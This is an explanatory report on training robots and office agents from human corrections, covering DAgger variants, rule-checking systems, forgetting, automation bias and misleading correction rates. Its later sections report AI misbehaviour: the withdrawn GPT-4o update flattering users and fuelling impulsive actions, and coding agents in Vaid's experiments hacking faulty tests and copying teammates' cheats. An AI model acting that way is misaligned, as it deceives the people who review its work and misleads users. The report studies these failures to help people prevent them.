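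If the expert can always steer the kart back to the middle within five decisions, *u* is about 5. With one mistake in 10,000 decisions, the bound for one lap falls from 100 to about 0.5, and doubling the length of the track only doubles it. But if a single wrong action can ruin the rest of the task, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is no better than before. The guarantee is therefore most useful when an expert could recover from the agent's mistakes.

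In the kart game, each round of DAgger added one lap of data. The agent almost never fell off the track after five rounds, and never did after 15. The gain was smaller in a handwriting test, where the program used its guess at one letter to help it read the next. DAgger raised the share of letters read correctly from 83.6% to 85.5%. The gain may have been smaller because a wrong guess changed only a small part of the information about the next letter.

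### Letting the person take over

People find it hard to give good corrections without being in control. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) explains that a driver whose steering wheel isn't controlling the car cannot feel the effect of each movement, so they may steer differently than usual. Some versions of DAgger switch control between the person and the agent at random, which makes the steering seem to lag and can cause the person to overcorrect.

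HG-DAgger, or human-gated DAgger, lets the person decide when to take over. The person watches the agent drive a car, takes control when the car gets into danger, and keeps control until it is safe again. The system records the person's actions only during these takeovers. After each round, it trains a new agent on the original demonstrations and all the takeovers so far.

Kelly and colleagues compared HG-DAgger with DAgger and with copying alone on a car that had to weave between stationary vehicles on a two-lane road. All three methods started with 10,000 recorded actions and added up to 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily. DAgger became unstable in later rounds, possibly because the person had less control and gave worse corrections.

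The researchers then tested the agents in a real car with simulated obstacles. The HG-DAgger agent had no collisions and never left the road. The DAgger agent had one collision and left the road once, while the agent trained only by copying had one collision and left the road six times. Kelly and colleagues caution that the test used only five arrangements of obstacles, too few to support firm conclusions.

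Takeovers can also help identify when an agent is likely to fail. The researchers trained several versions of the agent and measured how much their outputs differed when the person took over. They used the average difference from the later takeovers as a warning threshold. In simulation, collisions were about 12 times as common when the car started above the threshold as when it started below it. Software can use this kind of signal to determine when to call an operator, as Tang and Zhi's monitor does with camera views and planned movements.

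Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that HG-DAgger is unsuitable where a person can't quickly recognise danger and react to it.

### Corrections compared with more demonstrations

A fair test of takeovers should compare them with the same amount of extra data from ordinary demonstrations. Ai, Luey and colleagues (2026, *I3L*) did this in a Stanford-led study published in October. They tested eight tasks: two in simulation, two on a single real arm, and four on a real two-armed robot on wheels. The wheeled robot did household jobs that took 83 seconds on average.

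Operators correct the real robots using small motorised copies of the robots' arms. The copies follow the agent's movements, so they are already in the right position when the operator takes over. On the wheeled robot, the operator touches a grip to take control of the arms, torso and wheels together. When the operator lets go, the agent makes a new plan from the robot's current position.

The researchers trained each agent on 75 or 100 demonstrations. They compared two ways of adding data from 100 more attempts at the task. In one, an expert demonstrated the whole task 100 times. In the other, the agent made 25 attempts in each of four rounds, and the operator took over when it was about to fail. After each round, the researchers retrained the agent on the original demonstrations and all the takeovers so far. Finally, they tested the agents without human help.

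| Task | Before | After 100 more demonstrations | After 100 attempts with corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put strawberries in a bowl (simulated) | 53.2% | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Open a fridge and pick up a radio (simulated) | 39.6% | 30.4% | 90.0% |
| Hang up a mug | 24% | 68% | 92% |
| Insert a peg | 28% | 48% | 92% |
| Prepare a breakfast bowl | 4% | 76% | 96% |
| Pack books in a basket | 12% | 52% | 92% |
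| Put popcorn in a microwave | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Turn on a radio | 24% | 56% | 96% |
| Average | 25.6% | 58.3% | 93.9% |

Corrections worked better than demonstrations on every task. More demonstrations barely helped on the strawberry task and lowered success on the fridge task. Extra laps had also failed to help in the kart game.

Both groups had the same number of extra attempts, but an operator controls the robot throughout a demonstration and for only part of a corrected attempt. The agents trained on takeovers therefore probably learned from fewer human actions, which makes their advantage more impressive.

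Time under human control per attempt fell by 72% between the first and fourth rounds, and the number of takeovers by 63%. The agents also succeeded when tested alone, which is an important check because falling takeover rates can be misleading. The remaining takeovers were mostly at difficult points, so new corrections concentrated on what the agent had not yet learned. When the robot packed books, for instance, operators soon helped less with picking up the books but still often had to help it lift the basket by both handles.

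Retraining between rounds also helped. On the simulated tasks, the researchers compared four rounds of 25 attempts with a single batch of 100 attempts by the original agent. Four rounds raised success from 89.2% to 92.8% with the strawberries and from 80% to 90% with the fridge.

Corrections can also supply information that some demonstrations lack. In *Pixel-UMI*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) trained a robot on recordings of people using handheld grippers. The recordings captured how people moved but not how hard they pushed or pulled. On two long tasks that required two arms and a lot of contact with objects, two rounds of DAgger raised average task progress by 73 percentage points.

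### What to train on

A corrected attempt includes both the agent's actions and the operator's, so researchers must decide which to train on. Ai and colleagues compared four rules on the two simulated tasks, again using four rounds of 25 attempts.

| Training rule | Strawberries | Fridge and radio |
|---|---|---|
| No corrections | 53.2% | 39.6% |
| Demonstrations and everything in the corrected attempts | 10.8% | 88.0% |
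| Demonstrations, takeovers and some of the agent's own actions, with extra weight on takeovers (SIRIUS) | 78.8% | 71.6% |
| A separate model that adjusts the original agent's actions | 46.8% | 19.6% |
| Demonstrations and takeovers only (HG-DAgger) | 92.8% | 90.0% |

In the strawberry task, training on everything made the agent far worse than it had been without any corrections, probably because it learned to repeat the mistakes that had led the operator to take over. A company could cause the same problem by training its support agent on whole conversations, including the replies a clerk had to correct.

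On the fridge task, training on all the data worked almost as well as training on only the demonstrations and takeovers. The fridge agent started from a large model already trained on other robot data, while the strawberry agent learned its task mostly from scratch. This may explain why bad examples hurt the fridge agent less, but two tasks aren't enough to tell.

Each score in this comparison comes from one trained agent, tested 250 times. The many tests reduce the effect of luck in the starting positions, but they don't measure how much the score would vary if the researchers trained the agent again.

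The simulated corrections were also unusually good. A person decided when to take over, but a planning program with access to the exact state of the simulation then performed the correction. The real tasks used human corrections, but the researchers tested each agent only 25 times. A score of 23 out of 25 is consistent with a true success rate from about 75% to 98%. Corrections beat demonstrations by only five successes on the breakfast and popcorn tasks, which could be due to chance, although corrections did better on all eight tasks.

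Ai and colleagues compared only three operators, all working on the mug task. Over three rounds, the cumulative share of time under human control fell from 34.6% to 19.9% for one person but only from 16.4% to 14.7% for another. They also measured only the time operators spent controlling the robot, not the time they spent watching it, so the 72% fall does not mean that the job took 72% less of the operator's time. Retraining also takes time and computing power. A single training run for the larger model took about seven hours on eight high-end graphics processors.

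### Takeovers that come too late

HG-DAgger assumes the person takes over soon after something goes wrong. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) gives the example of a robot that leaves its path and heads for a tree. If the operator takes over just before the crash, the robot learns how to avoid a tree at the last moment but not how to stay on the path.

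Operators may take over late because they are distracted or because a small error becomes obvious only as it grows. They may also wait to see if the robot recovers, especially once it has become more reliable. As the robot improves, corrections may therefore come later and teach it less about preventing mistakes.

Zhu and colleagues measured the effect of delay on a simulated humanoid robot, using a program as the expert so that they could control the delay's length. They trained agents with HG-DAgger on equal amounts of data. With long delays, the agents' runs failed about three times as often as with short ones.

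An earlier method treated every situation shortly before a takeover as bad and the rest as good. That works poorly when takeovers are late, because the robot may have made its mistake much earlier, and some of its later actions may have been fine. Zhu and colleagues' method, Learning from Delayed Intervention, asks the expert to rate each takeover on a scale from 1 to 4:

- 1 means the agent had made only a minor mistake.
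- 2 means the mistake was significant, such as one that would cause a crash within ten steps.
- 3 means the agent would have failed without immediate help.
- 4 means the agent had already crashed or the expert could no longer save it.

The method assumes that the expert takes over when the agent's recent errors add up to more than the expert will tolerate. A late takeover means that the expert tolerated more. Suppose the expert takes over during one stretch of driving but not during another, and was at least as tolerant in the first. The first stretch must then contain more error. From many such pairs, the system learns a cost function *c*(*s*, *a*), which estimates how bad action *a* is in situation *s*. It sets the probability that stretch *i* is worse than stretch *j* to

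σ(C(i) − C(j)),

where *C* is the total of *c* over a stretch and σ is the same function that DPO uses. The system also adds random changes to the expert's actions and trains *c* to give larger changes a higher cost.

The agent then learns to minimise

c(s, a)² + (a − e)²,

where *a* is the action it would take and *e* is what the expert did. The second part applies only where the expert was in control. The first applies everywhere, so the agent can learn to avoid an early mistake even if nobody showed it the right action at that moment.

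Human experts supervised the agent in three simulated driving tests. On a busy motorway, 34% of the new method's runs ended in a crash or a similar failure, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. The new method had also learned from extra runs without supervision, and its failure rate rose to 50% when the researchers removed them. It rose to 58% when they replaced the experts' ratings with rough estimates of the delay.

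The improvement was smaller at a roundabout, where failures fell from 36% to 24%, and at a junction, where they fell from 45% to 40%. The motorway test used more than 2,200 takeovers, so the method may need a lot of data to produce large gains. The researchers also told the experts to tolerate larger mistakes as training went on, although some delays happened naturally. Nobody has yet shown that the method works as well on a real robot.

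### Exceeding the teacher

An agent that only copies an expert can't be expected to outperform the expert. An agent trained with reinforcement learning can, because it also tries its own actions and learns from the results.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that combines reinforcement learning with takeovers. An operator first spends about five minutes controlling the robot to produce examples of success and failure. The system uses the camera images to train a classifier that recognises whether the task is complete, usually with more than 95% accuracy. The operator then gives 20 to 30 demonstrations. After that, the robot practises, and the operator takes over when it gets stuck or runs into trouble.

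The robot learns a function *Q*(*s*, *a*), which estimates how likely action *a* is to lead to success and how soon. After each action, training moves the estimate towards

r + γQ(s′, a′).

Here *r* is the reward, which is 1 if the classifier detects success and 0 otherwise, *s*′ is the new situation, *a*′ is the robot's next action, and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ were 0.99, a success 50 steps away would be worth about 0.61, and one 25 steps away about 0.78. Training therefore rewards the robot for finding faster methods than the operator showed it.

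Half of each training batch comes from a store of demonstrations and takeovers. The other half comes from the robot's practice, which also includes the takeovers. The operator's actions therefore strongly influence what the robot tries, but the robot can abandon them if it finds better ones.

HIL-SERL reached a 100% success rate on ten tasks, including assembling parts of a computer, a shelf and a car dashboard. Nine of the tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and fitting a flexible timing belt took six. Luo and colleagues also trained robots to copy the same amount of human data. Those robots succeeded 29% of the time at inserting a memory card and 2% of the time at fitting the timing belt. They took 8.3 seconds to insert the card, while HIL-SERL took 4.8. Across the tasks, HIL-SERL was on average 1.8 times as fast as the copying robots, and Luo and colleagues describe its speed as superhuman.

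Operators can still help too much. If they regularly make long takeovers that finish the task, the robot overestimates how much its earlier actions contributed to the success, which can make training unstable. Luo and colleagues recommend making short, specific corrections and letting the robot explore the rest of the time. A support agent could make the same mistake if a clerk often rescued its conversations and the shop recorded them as successes.

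*ReF-HIL* (2026) develops this approach further by shaping the robot's estimates around the actions people take. It compares the result with HG-DAgger and HIL-SERL on five real tasks.

HIL-SERL trains a small model for each task. π*0.6 (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) applies reinforcement learning and takeovers to a much larger model from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. This model turns camera images and a written instruction, such as a request to make an espresso, into robot movements.

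Their method, called RECAP, first trains the model on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many tasks and robots, and then on demonstrations of one task. Next, the robot attempts that task. Someone labels each attempt a success or failure, and an expert takes over during some of them. The system also trains a value function, *V*, and updates it with the results of these attempts. *V* predicts how many steps remain until success, expressed as a negative number, so it is −100 when 100 steps remain. Failed attempts get a very low value.

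The system uses *V* to judge what the robot did. Over a stretch of *N* steps, the advantage is

A = −N + V(after) − V(before).

Suppose the robot seems to be 100 steps from finishing, and 50 steps later it seems to be 30 steps away. The advantage is 100 − 50 − 30, or 20, because the robot has saved 20 steps compared with the prediction. The system marks actions with a high enough advantage as positive and the rest as negative, except that it marks all of the expert's corrections as positive. It then trains the model on everything, with each action's mark as part of the input. When the robot works, the system instructs it to produce positive actions.

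This avoids the problem that ruined the strawberry agent. The model can learn from its bad actions without treating them as examples to copy.

On the hardest tasks, which included making espresso and folding varied laundry, RECAP more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. The robot made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption. These are the company's own results. The models it compared with RECAP also differed in other parts of their training, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from takeovers.

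Amin and colleagues don't expect takeovers alone to be enough. A takeover disrupts the task, its quality varies even among experts, and it can't easily teach a robot to move a little faster throughout. They use takeovers mainly to correct large mistakes and to show the robot solutions it would struggle to find on its own. The robot then improves its speed and other details through practice.

### How office work differs

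Robots give the clearest evidence of improvement partly because they repeat the same task. Each agent in the *I3L* study practised and was tested on the same task, with objects in different places. Nobody tested whether correcting an agent as it hung mugs also made it better at inserting pegs. Some office work is similarly repetitive, such as the shop's January returns, but much of it isn't. The weak results on MemoryBench suggest that corrections help less when later tasks have little in common with earlier ones.

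A robot's success is also easy to check. For example, a camera can often show whether a radio is on. A customer service agent's success is harder to check, because a customer who receives a refund will probably be pleased whether or not the shop should have paid it. Judging success by substitutes such as users' reactions can teach an agent the wrong thing, as Cursor found.

Robots also learn from operators who can usually do the task themselves, and both HG-DAgger and RECAP treat every correction as right. Office experts are often less reliable, like the radiologists who missed many of the AI's wrong suggestions, and these methods would teach an agent the experts' mistakes too.

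Finally, a robot's operator can usually see a mistake within seconds and recover from it. A support agent's mistake may go unnoticed until the customer complains weeks later, and the shop may be unable to get back a refund it has paid. Coding is closer to robotics in this respect, because automated tests can reveal some mistakes within minutes and programmers can undo most changes before release.

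A shop could create some of these conditions by letting its agent practise on closed cases with known outcomes. Clerks could take over as soon as the agent made a mistake, and no customer would receive the wrong reply.

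## Why a correction loop can stall or make an agent worse

An agent can get worse even when every correction a clerk makes is right for its own case. The problem often starts when a program later turns a correction into a rule or the shop trains the agent on it.

### New rules that break old cases

Suppose the clerk refunds the headphones, and a program infers the rule "Refund anything bought in December." The agent now handles late returns of presents correctly, but it also refunds a customer who bought boots for himself and wore them for seven weeks. If the shop retests only the headphones case, it will conclude that the rule works.

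*GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to catch such rules before they take effect. Its agent looks up data, checks medication orders and writes new entries in simulated hospital records. It reads a small library of "skills", short texts that each describe a situation, a rule for it and a contrasting example. The library starts empty and changes in four steps.

1. The agent attempts a batch of 48 tasks, and a language model labels each failure by its cause, such as a missing date filter.
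2. The model proposes up to four changes to the library, starting with the commonest causes. Each change adds, rewrites or deletes a skill.
3. The system tries out each change on a probe, a set of 36 tasks from outside that batch. The agent had earlier failed half of them and passed the other half.
4. The system applies the best change that meets two conditions. If none does, the library stays as it is.

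Let *F*₀ be the number of previously failed tasks that the agent solves with the current library, and *R*₀ the number of previously passed tasks that it now fails. *F* and *R* are the same counts with the proposed change. The system accepts the change only if

(F − F₀) − (R − R₀) > 0 and R ≤ R₀.

The change must therefore do more good than harm, and it must not increase regressions. Suppose *F*₀ is 3 and *R*₀ is 1. The system rejects a rule that raises *F* to 9 and *R* to 3 because it breaks two more tasks, even though it fixes six more. A rule that raises *F* to 6 and leaves *R* at 1 passes.

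The open model gpt-oss-120b went from 40.6% to 88.8% on held-out tasks from MedAgentBench, which tests such record-keeping. The best of five other self-improvement methods reached 67.8%. Four other models gained between 17 and 40 points. Moll and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered.

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| No skills | 40.6% |
| One new change per batch, unchecked | 40.1% |
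| Up to four new changes per batch, unchecked | 63.5% |
| Probe run, but change chosen at random | 67.2% |
| Probe counts fixes and ignores regressions | 80.2% |
| Probe counts both, but allows new regressions | 81.8% |
| Full system | 88.8% |

Moll and colleagues' conclusion that unchecked skills are no better than none holds for the version that made one change per batch, but not for the version that made up to four, which scored 23 points higher than the agent without skills. By that comparison, the checks account for about half of the improvement. The versions that left out part of the system had only three training runs each, and scores varied widely in some of them.

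The same checks also improved the five other methods by 1.6 to 15 points on familiar kinds of task, but did not help them on new kinds. Moll and colleagues attribute the difference to GRASP's small library, which averaged five skills and which the system could revise and prune.

A probe can only detect damage to the kinds of case it contains. On a second benchmark with new kinds of task, three of the five models scored lower with GRASP's skills than without skills. DeepSeek V4 Flash dropped from 83.6% to 67.0%, although its results varied a lot between runs. A small probe can also miss damage by chance. If a rule breaks 5% of the cases the agent used to get right, a probe with 18 of those cases has a 40% chance of including none that broke. At a shop where the agent gets 1,800 cases a day right, that rule would cause 90 new mistakes a day. The shop would need to test about 300 cases the agent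 used to get right to have a 95% chance of catching a rule that breaks 1% of them.

Testing also takes a lot of computation. GRASP ran 411 probe attempts for each batch of 48 tasks. It learned from the benchmark's correct answers, whereas a clerk's corrections would sometimes be wrong.

New instructions don't fix some errors. On the second benchmark, the most common reason GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 failed was that they used up their limit of eight actions on searches with several pages of results. No method taught them to avoid this. A clerk could keep correcting such an agent without effect, because a developer probably needs to change the limit or the search tool.

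### Checking a rule before an expert approves it

Agent Gym, Google Cloud's framework, doesn't change the agent but corrects its output afterwards. An expert describes a mistake in ordinary language, and a language model turns the description into a rule with exact conditions, such as a vendor's name or a range of amounts. Ordinary software checks whether a case meets the conditions, so the same case always gives the same result. A language model may still generate the replacement text when the right answer depends on context.

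Before the expert can approve a rule, a program puts it through three checks.

- The rule must have a valid format.
- It must match the case the expert was correcting. If it doesn't, the language model broadens it.
- It should not match unintended cases in a sample of past work. If it does, the language model narrows it.

The program repeats the checks up to three times and warns the expert if unwanted matches remain. The language model can't skip the checks because they are in the code, not in its instructions.

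The program checks only which cases a rule applies to. It doesn't check whether the rule gives them the right answer, so the process doesn't guarantee a rule's correctness, although Omran and colleagues write that it does. It might also make a good rule too narrow. The January rule ought to match other late presents in the sample, but the program counts every other match as collateral and might restrict the rule to headphones, which the expert would have to notice.

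Omran and colleagues built a working system for processing invoices and tested its components, but they don't report whether invoice accuracy improved. GRASP measured improvement but involved no human experts. A business could combine the two designs by running each proposed rule on a probe and showing the clerk the results before asking for approval.

### Conflicting and outdated corrections

One clerk refunds opened headphones, and another refuses for hygiene reasons. If the shop treats both decisions as correct, what the agent learns depends on who was working that day.

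Such disagreement is common when a task calls for interpretation. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had groups of 15 to 20 people assign themes to the same excerpts from community conversations. Agreement was low to medium, depending on the theme.

Much feedback also contains no general lesson. Li and colleagues, whose system sorts users' feedback before training on it, found that only 19% of the pieces in real conversations concerned something every good answer would need. Another 43% were optional refinements, and 38% were unclear, irrelevant, in conflict with the original request, or requests for something new. These shares are approximate because a language model did the sorting.

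Averaging can't settle a disagreement over policy, because an agent that refunds half of all opened headphones satisfies neither clerk. In the Carnegie Mellon study, merging several people's agents into one gave mixed results. *Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a process for resolving disputes. A person and an AI judge label each sampled conversation separately. If they disagree, a more skilled reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning, and decides. Top annotators audit a sample of these decisions, and a small group of experts can overrule them. In the shop, a manager could rule on opened headphones once, and the ruling would replace both clerks' corrections.

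A correction can also go out of date. If the shop ends its January exception, the agent will keep granting refunds under the stored rule until someone removes it. Agent Gym records who approved each rule and when, backs up the rules before every change, and lets staff switch a rule off without deleting it. It also checks for overlapping rules, but it doesn't yet track how well each rule performs or retire old ones.

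Omran and colleagues propose flagging any rule that has not matched a case for some time. This would flag a valid January rule every summer and miss an obsolete rule that applies every day. They also propose checking whether the output was right after each rule changed it, which would be more likely to find the obsolete rule. The shop could also give seasonal rules an end date and ask a clerk to renew them.

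Test cases go out of date too. If the shop's regression test still expects refunds in late January, an agent that follows the new policy will fail it, and the loop will stall. The evaluation system for business agents therefore also updates its reference labels.

### Forgetting

A model uses the same weights for every task. If the shop trains the agent only on January returns, the training loss measures only how well it handles those returns, so nothing penalises changes that make it worse at tracing lost parcels. When a model loses earlier skills this way, researchers call it catastrophic forgetting.

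Overall accuracy can rise even as an agent gets worse at one kind of case. If accuracy rises from 90% to 92% on ordinary cases, which make up 95% of the work, and falls from 90% to 70% on suspected fraud, which makes up the rest, overall accuracy still rises to 90.9%. *A Classifier That Teaches Itself* (2026), a paper on document-sorting software, says this risk is why few companies allow automatic retraining. Many leave their classifiers unchanged, and accuracy falls as the documents change. The paper's remedy is a frozen evaluation gate, a fixed test that each retrained version must pass before it replaces the old one. In the shop, such a test would need a separate score for fraud.

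Developers can also reduce forgetting during training. One way is to keep the old examples in the mix, as DAgger does when it trains each new robot controller on all the data so far. Li and colleagues instead add a term that holds the model close to its original behaviour. At each position in a reply, training minimises

KL(π ‖ π_fix) + λ KL(π ‖ π₀).

Here π is the model in training, π_fix is the original model when it can see the needed fixes, and π₀ is the original model without them. The first term moves the model towards the corrected behaviour, and the second penalises any move away from the old behaviour. A larger λ makes the model learn less and forget less. After training on real users' feedback, the 14-billion-parameter Ministral model's score on 12,032 difficult questions about knowledge and reasoning changed by only 0.11 points. Li and colleagues also trained only small adapters,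 which limit how much a model can change, so the second term may not be the only reason the score changed so little.

Agents that learn through stored text can also lose abilities. In the GRASP study, one simpler method added a note after every failed task and never removed any. DeepSeek V4 Flash scored 35.0% with these notes and 47.7% without them. Results varied widely between runs, and some other models did no worse with the notes. Several of the methods ended up giving the agent 34,000 to 53,000 tokens of text, compared with 5,600 for GRASP. Moll and colleagues think useful instructions get lost among irrelevant ones. If so, a shop has to delete old notes as well as check new ones.

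### Errors that never enter the record

The shop chooses cases for review by their cost or risk, so its corrections don't come from a typical sample of its work. Suppose clerks review all 200 large refunds in a day and a random 90 of the other 1,800 cases. Large refunds then make up 69% of the record but only 10% of the work, so an agent trained on the record may be too suspicious of ordinary returns. The shop can correct for this by counting each randomly chosen case 20 times, since it stands for 20 cases. This works only if every kind of case has some chance of review.

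Selection can also happen within a case. In *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), people corrected the boxes an AI system had drawn around objects in images. Some people saw cues marking the boxes whose position the system was unsure of, and they edited the other boxes less often than people who saw no cues. This is a sensible use of time if the system's uncertainty estimates are accurate. If they aren't, people leave in place mistakes that the system was confident about, and the next version trains on them as if someone had confirmed them. The study recommends rechecking the estimates each time the system retrains.

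### Reviewers who follow the agent's answer

When automation bias leads a clerk to approve a wrong draft, it affects the shop's records as well as that case. The shop may store the draft as an example of good work, and may even use the approval to measure the agent's accuracy.

Schroeder and colleagues tested how far this can distort a measurement. They used 200 excerpts from conversations about health and vaccination in New York. Five people labelled each excerpt from a list of 20 themes, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. The researchers then graded GPT-4's labels against the people's using the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when labels are missing or wrongly added.

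GPT-4's labels scored 0.47 against those of people who had worked without help, and the same labels scored 0.79 against those of people who had seen its suggestions. A smaller Llama model's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79. People working without help applied one theme, "basing decisions on data", to 4 excerpts, while those who had seen GPT-4's suggestions applied it to 19. The suggestions made people more confident but not faster.

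Having several reviewers wasn't a safeguard. When the screen highlighted GPT-4's labels in advance, all five reviewers chose the same 38% of them, compared with 8% when reviewers saw no suggestions. Airbnb's filter wouldn't catch this problem, because it checked only for inconsistent annotations.

The participants were crowdworkers on a subjective task, and some of GPT-4's suggestions may have helped them notice themes they had overlooked. Experts might be less influenced by the suggestions. Even so, the shop shouldn't test its agent against replies that clerks wrote by editing the agent's drafts.

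How reviewers record corrections also affects how many they make. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people check greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from company reports. Half only had to mark a figure as wrong, and the other half also had to enter the right one. The extra work led people to make fewer corrections and miss more errors, but overall accuracy did not fall because they also rejected fewer correct figures. An agent learns more from an edit than from a rejection, but reviewers who are asked for edits may record fewer errors.

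People caught 82% of misspelled or invented figures but only 31% of errors that took an understanding of the reporting rules to recognise. A record of corrections may therefore contain many typing errors and few of the mistakes of judgment that an agent most needs to learn about. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference. People who were more sceptical of AI missed fewer errors but also rejected more correct figures.

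Replacing the human reviewer with a model doesn't remove the bias. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) found that AI judges also lean towards an earlier verdict. On labelled industry data, a wrong earlier label blocked 48% of error corrections and reversed about 10% of correct judgments. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) adds that a judge misses errors when it can't see the evidence for them. If software automatically acts on the judge's unreliable reports, the result can be worse than leaving the work alone. For example, a judge that doesn't know about the January exception could make the agent change a correct refund to a refusal.

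The remedy is to have reviewers do a first review without seeing anyone else's answer, as in the evaluation system for business agents. The shop could measure the agent with a small random sample of these reviews and teach it with the edited drafts. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* also recommends checking repairs with a measure from outside the loop.

### Learning to please the reviewer

An agent that learns from approval can become better at winning approval without becoming better at its job. The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-documented example. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

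OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which score answers for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like them. OpenAI believes that adding user ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

For example, suppose a customer wants to return worn boots. An honest refusal scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on customer ratings, while a vague, soothing promise scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the reward and the main signal for the rest, the refusal earns the higher reward, 0.74 to 0.66. If ratings count for 40%, the promise earns the higher reward, 0.72 to 0.68, although neither signal has changed.

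Before release, OpenAI's standard evaluations found no serious problem with the update, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery in its release process. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called that the wrong decision.

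The release finished on a Friday, and the problem was clear by Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. To recover as quickly, the shop would need to keep the old version and watch the new one closely.

OpenAI wrote in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the problem, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In a fuller account, it also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to experts' hands-on testing, and block a release over problems with the model's behaviour even when user tests looked good. OpenAI published that account within a week of starting the withdrawal, too early to show how well these measures worked. Other companies, such as GitHub, have also moved beyond simple approval.

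Ordinary users gave the ratings, but it was the experts who noticed something wrong. Mitchell and colleagues warn that experts can still reward a pleasing style. A shop can reduce the risk by checking some approved replies against later outcomes, such as whether the policy allowed the promised refund.

### Rejected answers that agents copy

When a clerk rejects a draft, the shop expects the agent to stop producing similar drafts. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) tested whether rejection has that effect when coding agents can see one another's work. The 17 experiments involved 20,111 agents, most of them running GPT-5.6 Luna.

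Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which no correct solution could pass. Its instructions were not to write code to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example with code that recognised the test and returned the expected answer.

Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams, the agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat in the file, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most agents also copied a cheat marked as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats. The next agents saw the cheats with the reviewer's verdicts, and 59 of the 172 cheated.

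One explanation is that a rejected cheat still shows how to pass the test, which no honest solution does. The label also affects copying, which fell from 96% to 68% when an added line said that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater.

Early warnings worked better. An honest agent could post a chat message naming the faulty test and the rule. After such a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the teammate's cheat had no label, but 82% did if the system had already accepted the cheat. In teams with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Warnings also slowed the spread of cheating in networks of 256 agents, where 12% cheated after three rounds, compared with 30% when the honest agents stayed silent.

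Agents carried the habit of cheating over to new problems mainly within a single conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated on the next problem, compared with 32% of those that started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Starting a new session may therefore remove much of the effect.

These experiments used an unusual task that agents could not pass honestly, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. The reviewer was an AI, and nobody trained the models on its verdicts. The effect also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But in another study Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

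Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then. Vaid didn't test whether deleting a rejected cheat from the shared file would stop the copying. *The Digital Apprentice* suggests keeping rejected answers as a memory of what not to do, but Vaid's results make that look risky. However, past mistakes did help the agents in Hassell and colleagues' experiments, where each mistake came with a critique that began with the right answer. If the shop lets its agent read the rejected refusal to refund the headphones, it should include the clerk's refund and the January rule alongside it.

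## Whether the loop improves the service or slows it

### What a falling correction rate means

The easiest way to check whether an agent is learning is to count how often experts still correct it. If clerks changed 20% of the shop's drafts in spring and 8% in autumn, the agent seems to have improved a great deal. But the count also depends on how well the clerks spot errors. Leaving false corrections aside,

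correction rate = q × c,

where *q* is the agent's true error rate and *c* is the catch rate.

Suppose errors fall from 25% to 20% of drafts while the catch rate falls from 80% to 40%, perhaps because the clerks have come to trust the agent. Corrections fall from 20% to 8% of drafts, so the agent appears to make 60% fewer errors when it makes only 20% fewer. Customers are worse off, because the share of drafts that go out wrong, *q*(1 − *c*), rises from 5% to 12%.

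False corrections add (1 − *q*)*f* to the count. If *R* is the whole correction rate, the true error rate is

q = (R − f) / (c − f).

With *f* at 2%, the shop would record corrections on 21.5% of drafts at first and 9.6% later. If it assumed that clerks still caught 80% of errors, the formula would give a current error rate of 9.7%, less than half the real rate. The shop therefore needs a fresh estimate of *c*, for example from planted errors, each time it draws conclusions from the correction rate.

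Records of code review have the same ambiguity. Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, which a colleague reviews before it joins the main code. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI agents in public projects during 2025. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%, and comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%.

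The agents may have made half as many errors, or the reviewers may have caught half as many. Yu, Jia and colleagues think the second is more likely. Reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most, and approvals of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months. But better agents would also give reviewers less to comment on, and would raise approvals only for agent-written changes. The researchers acknowledge that they did not measure code quality directly.

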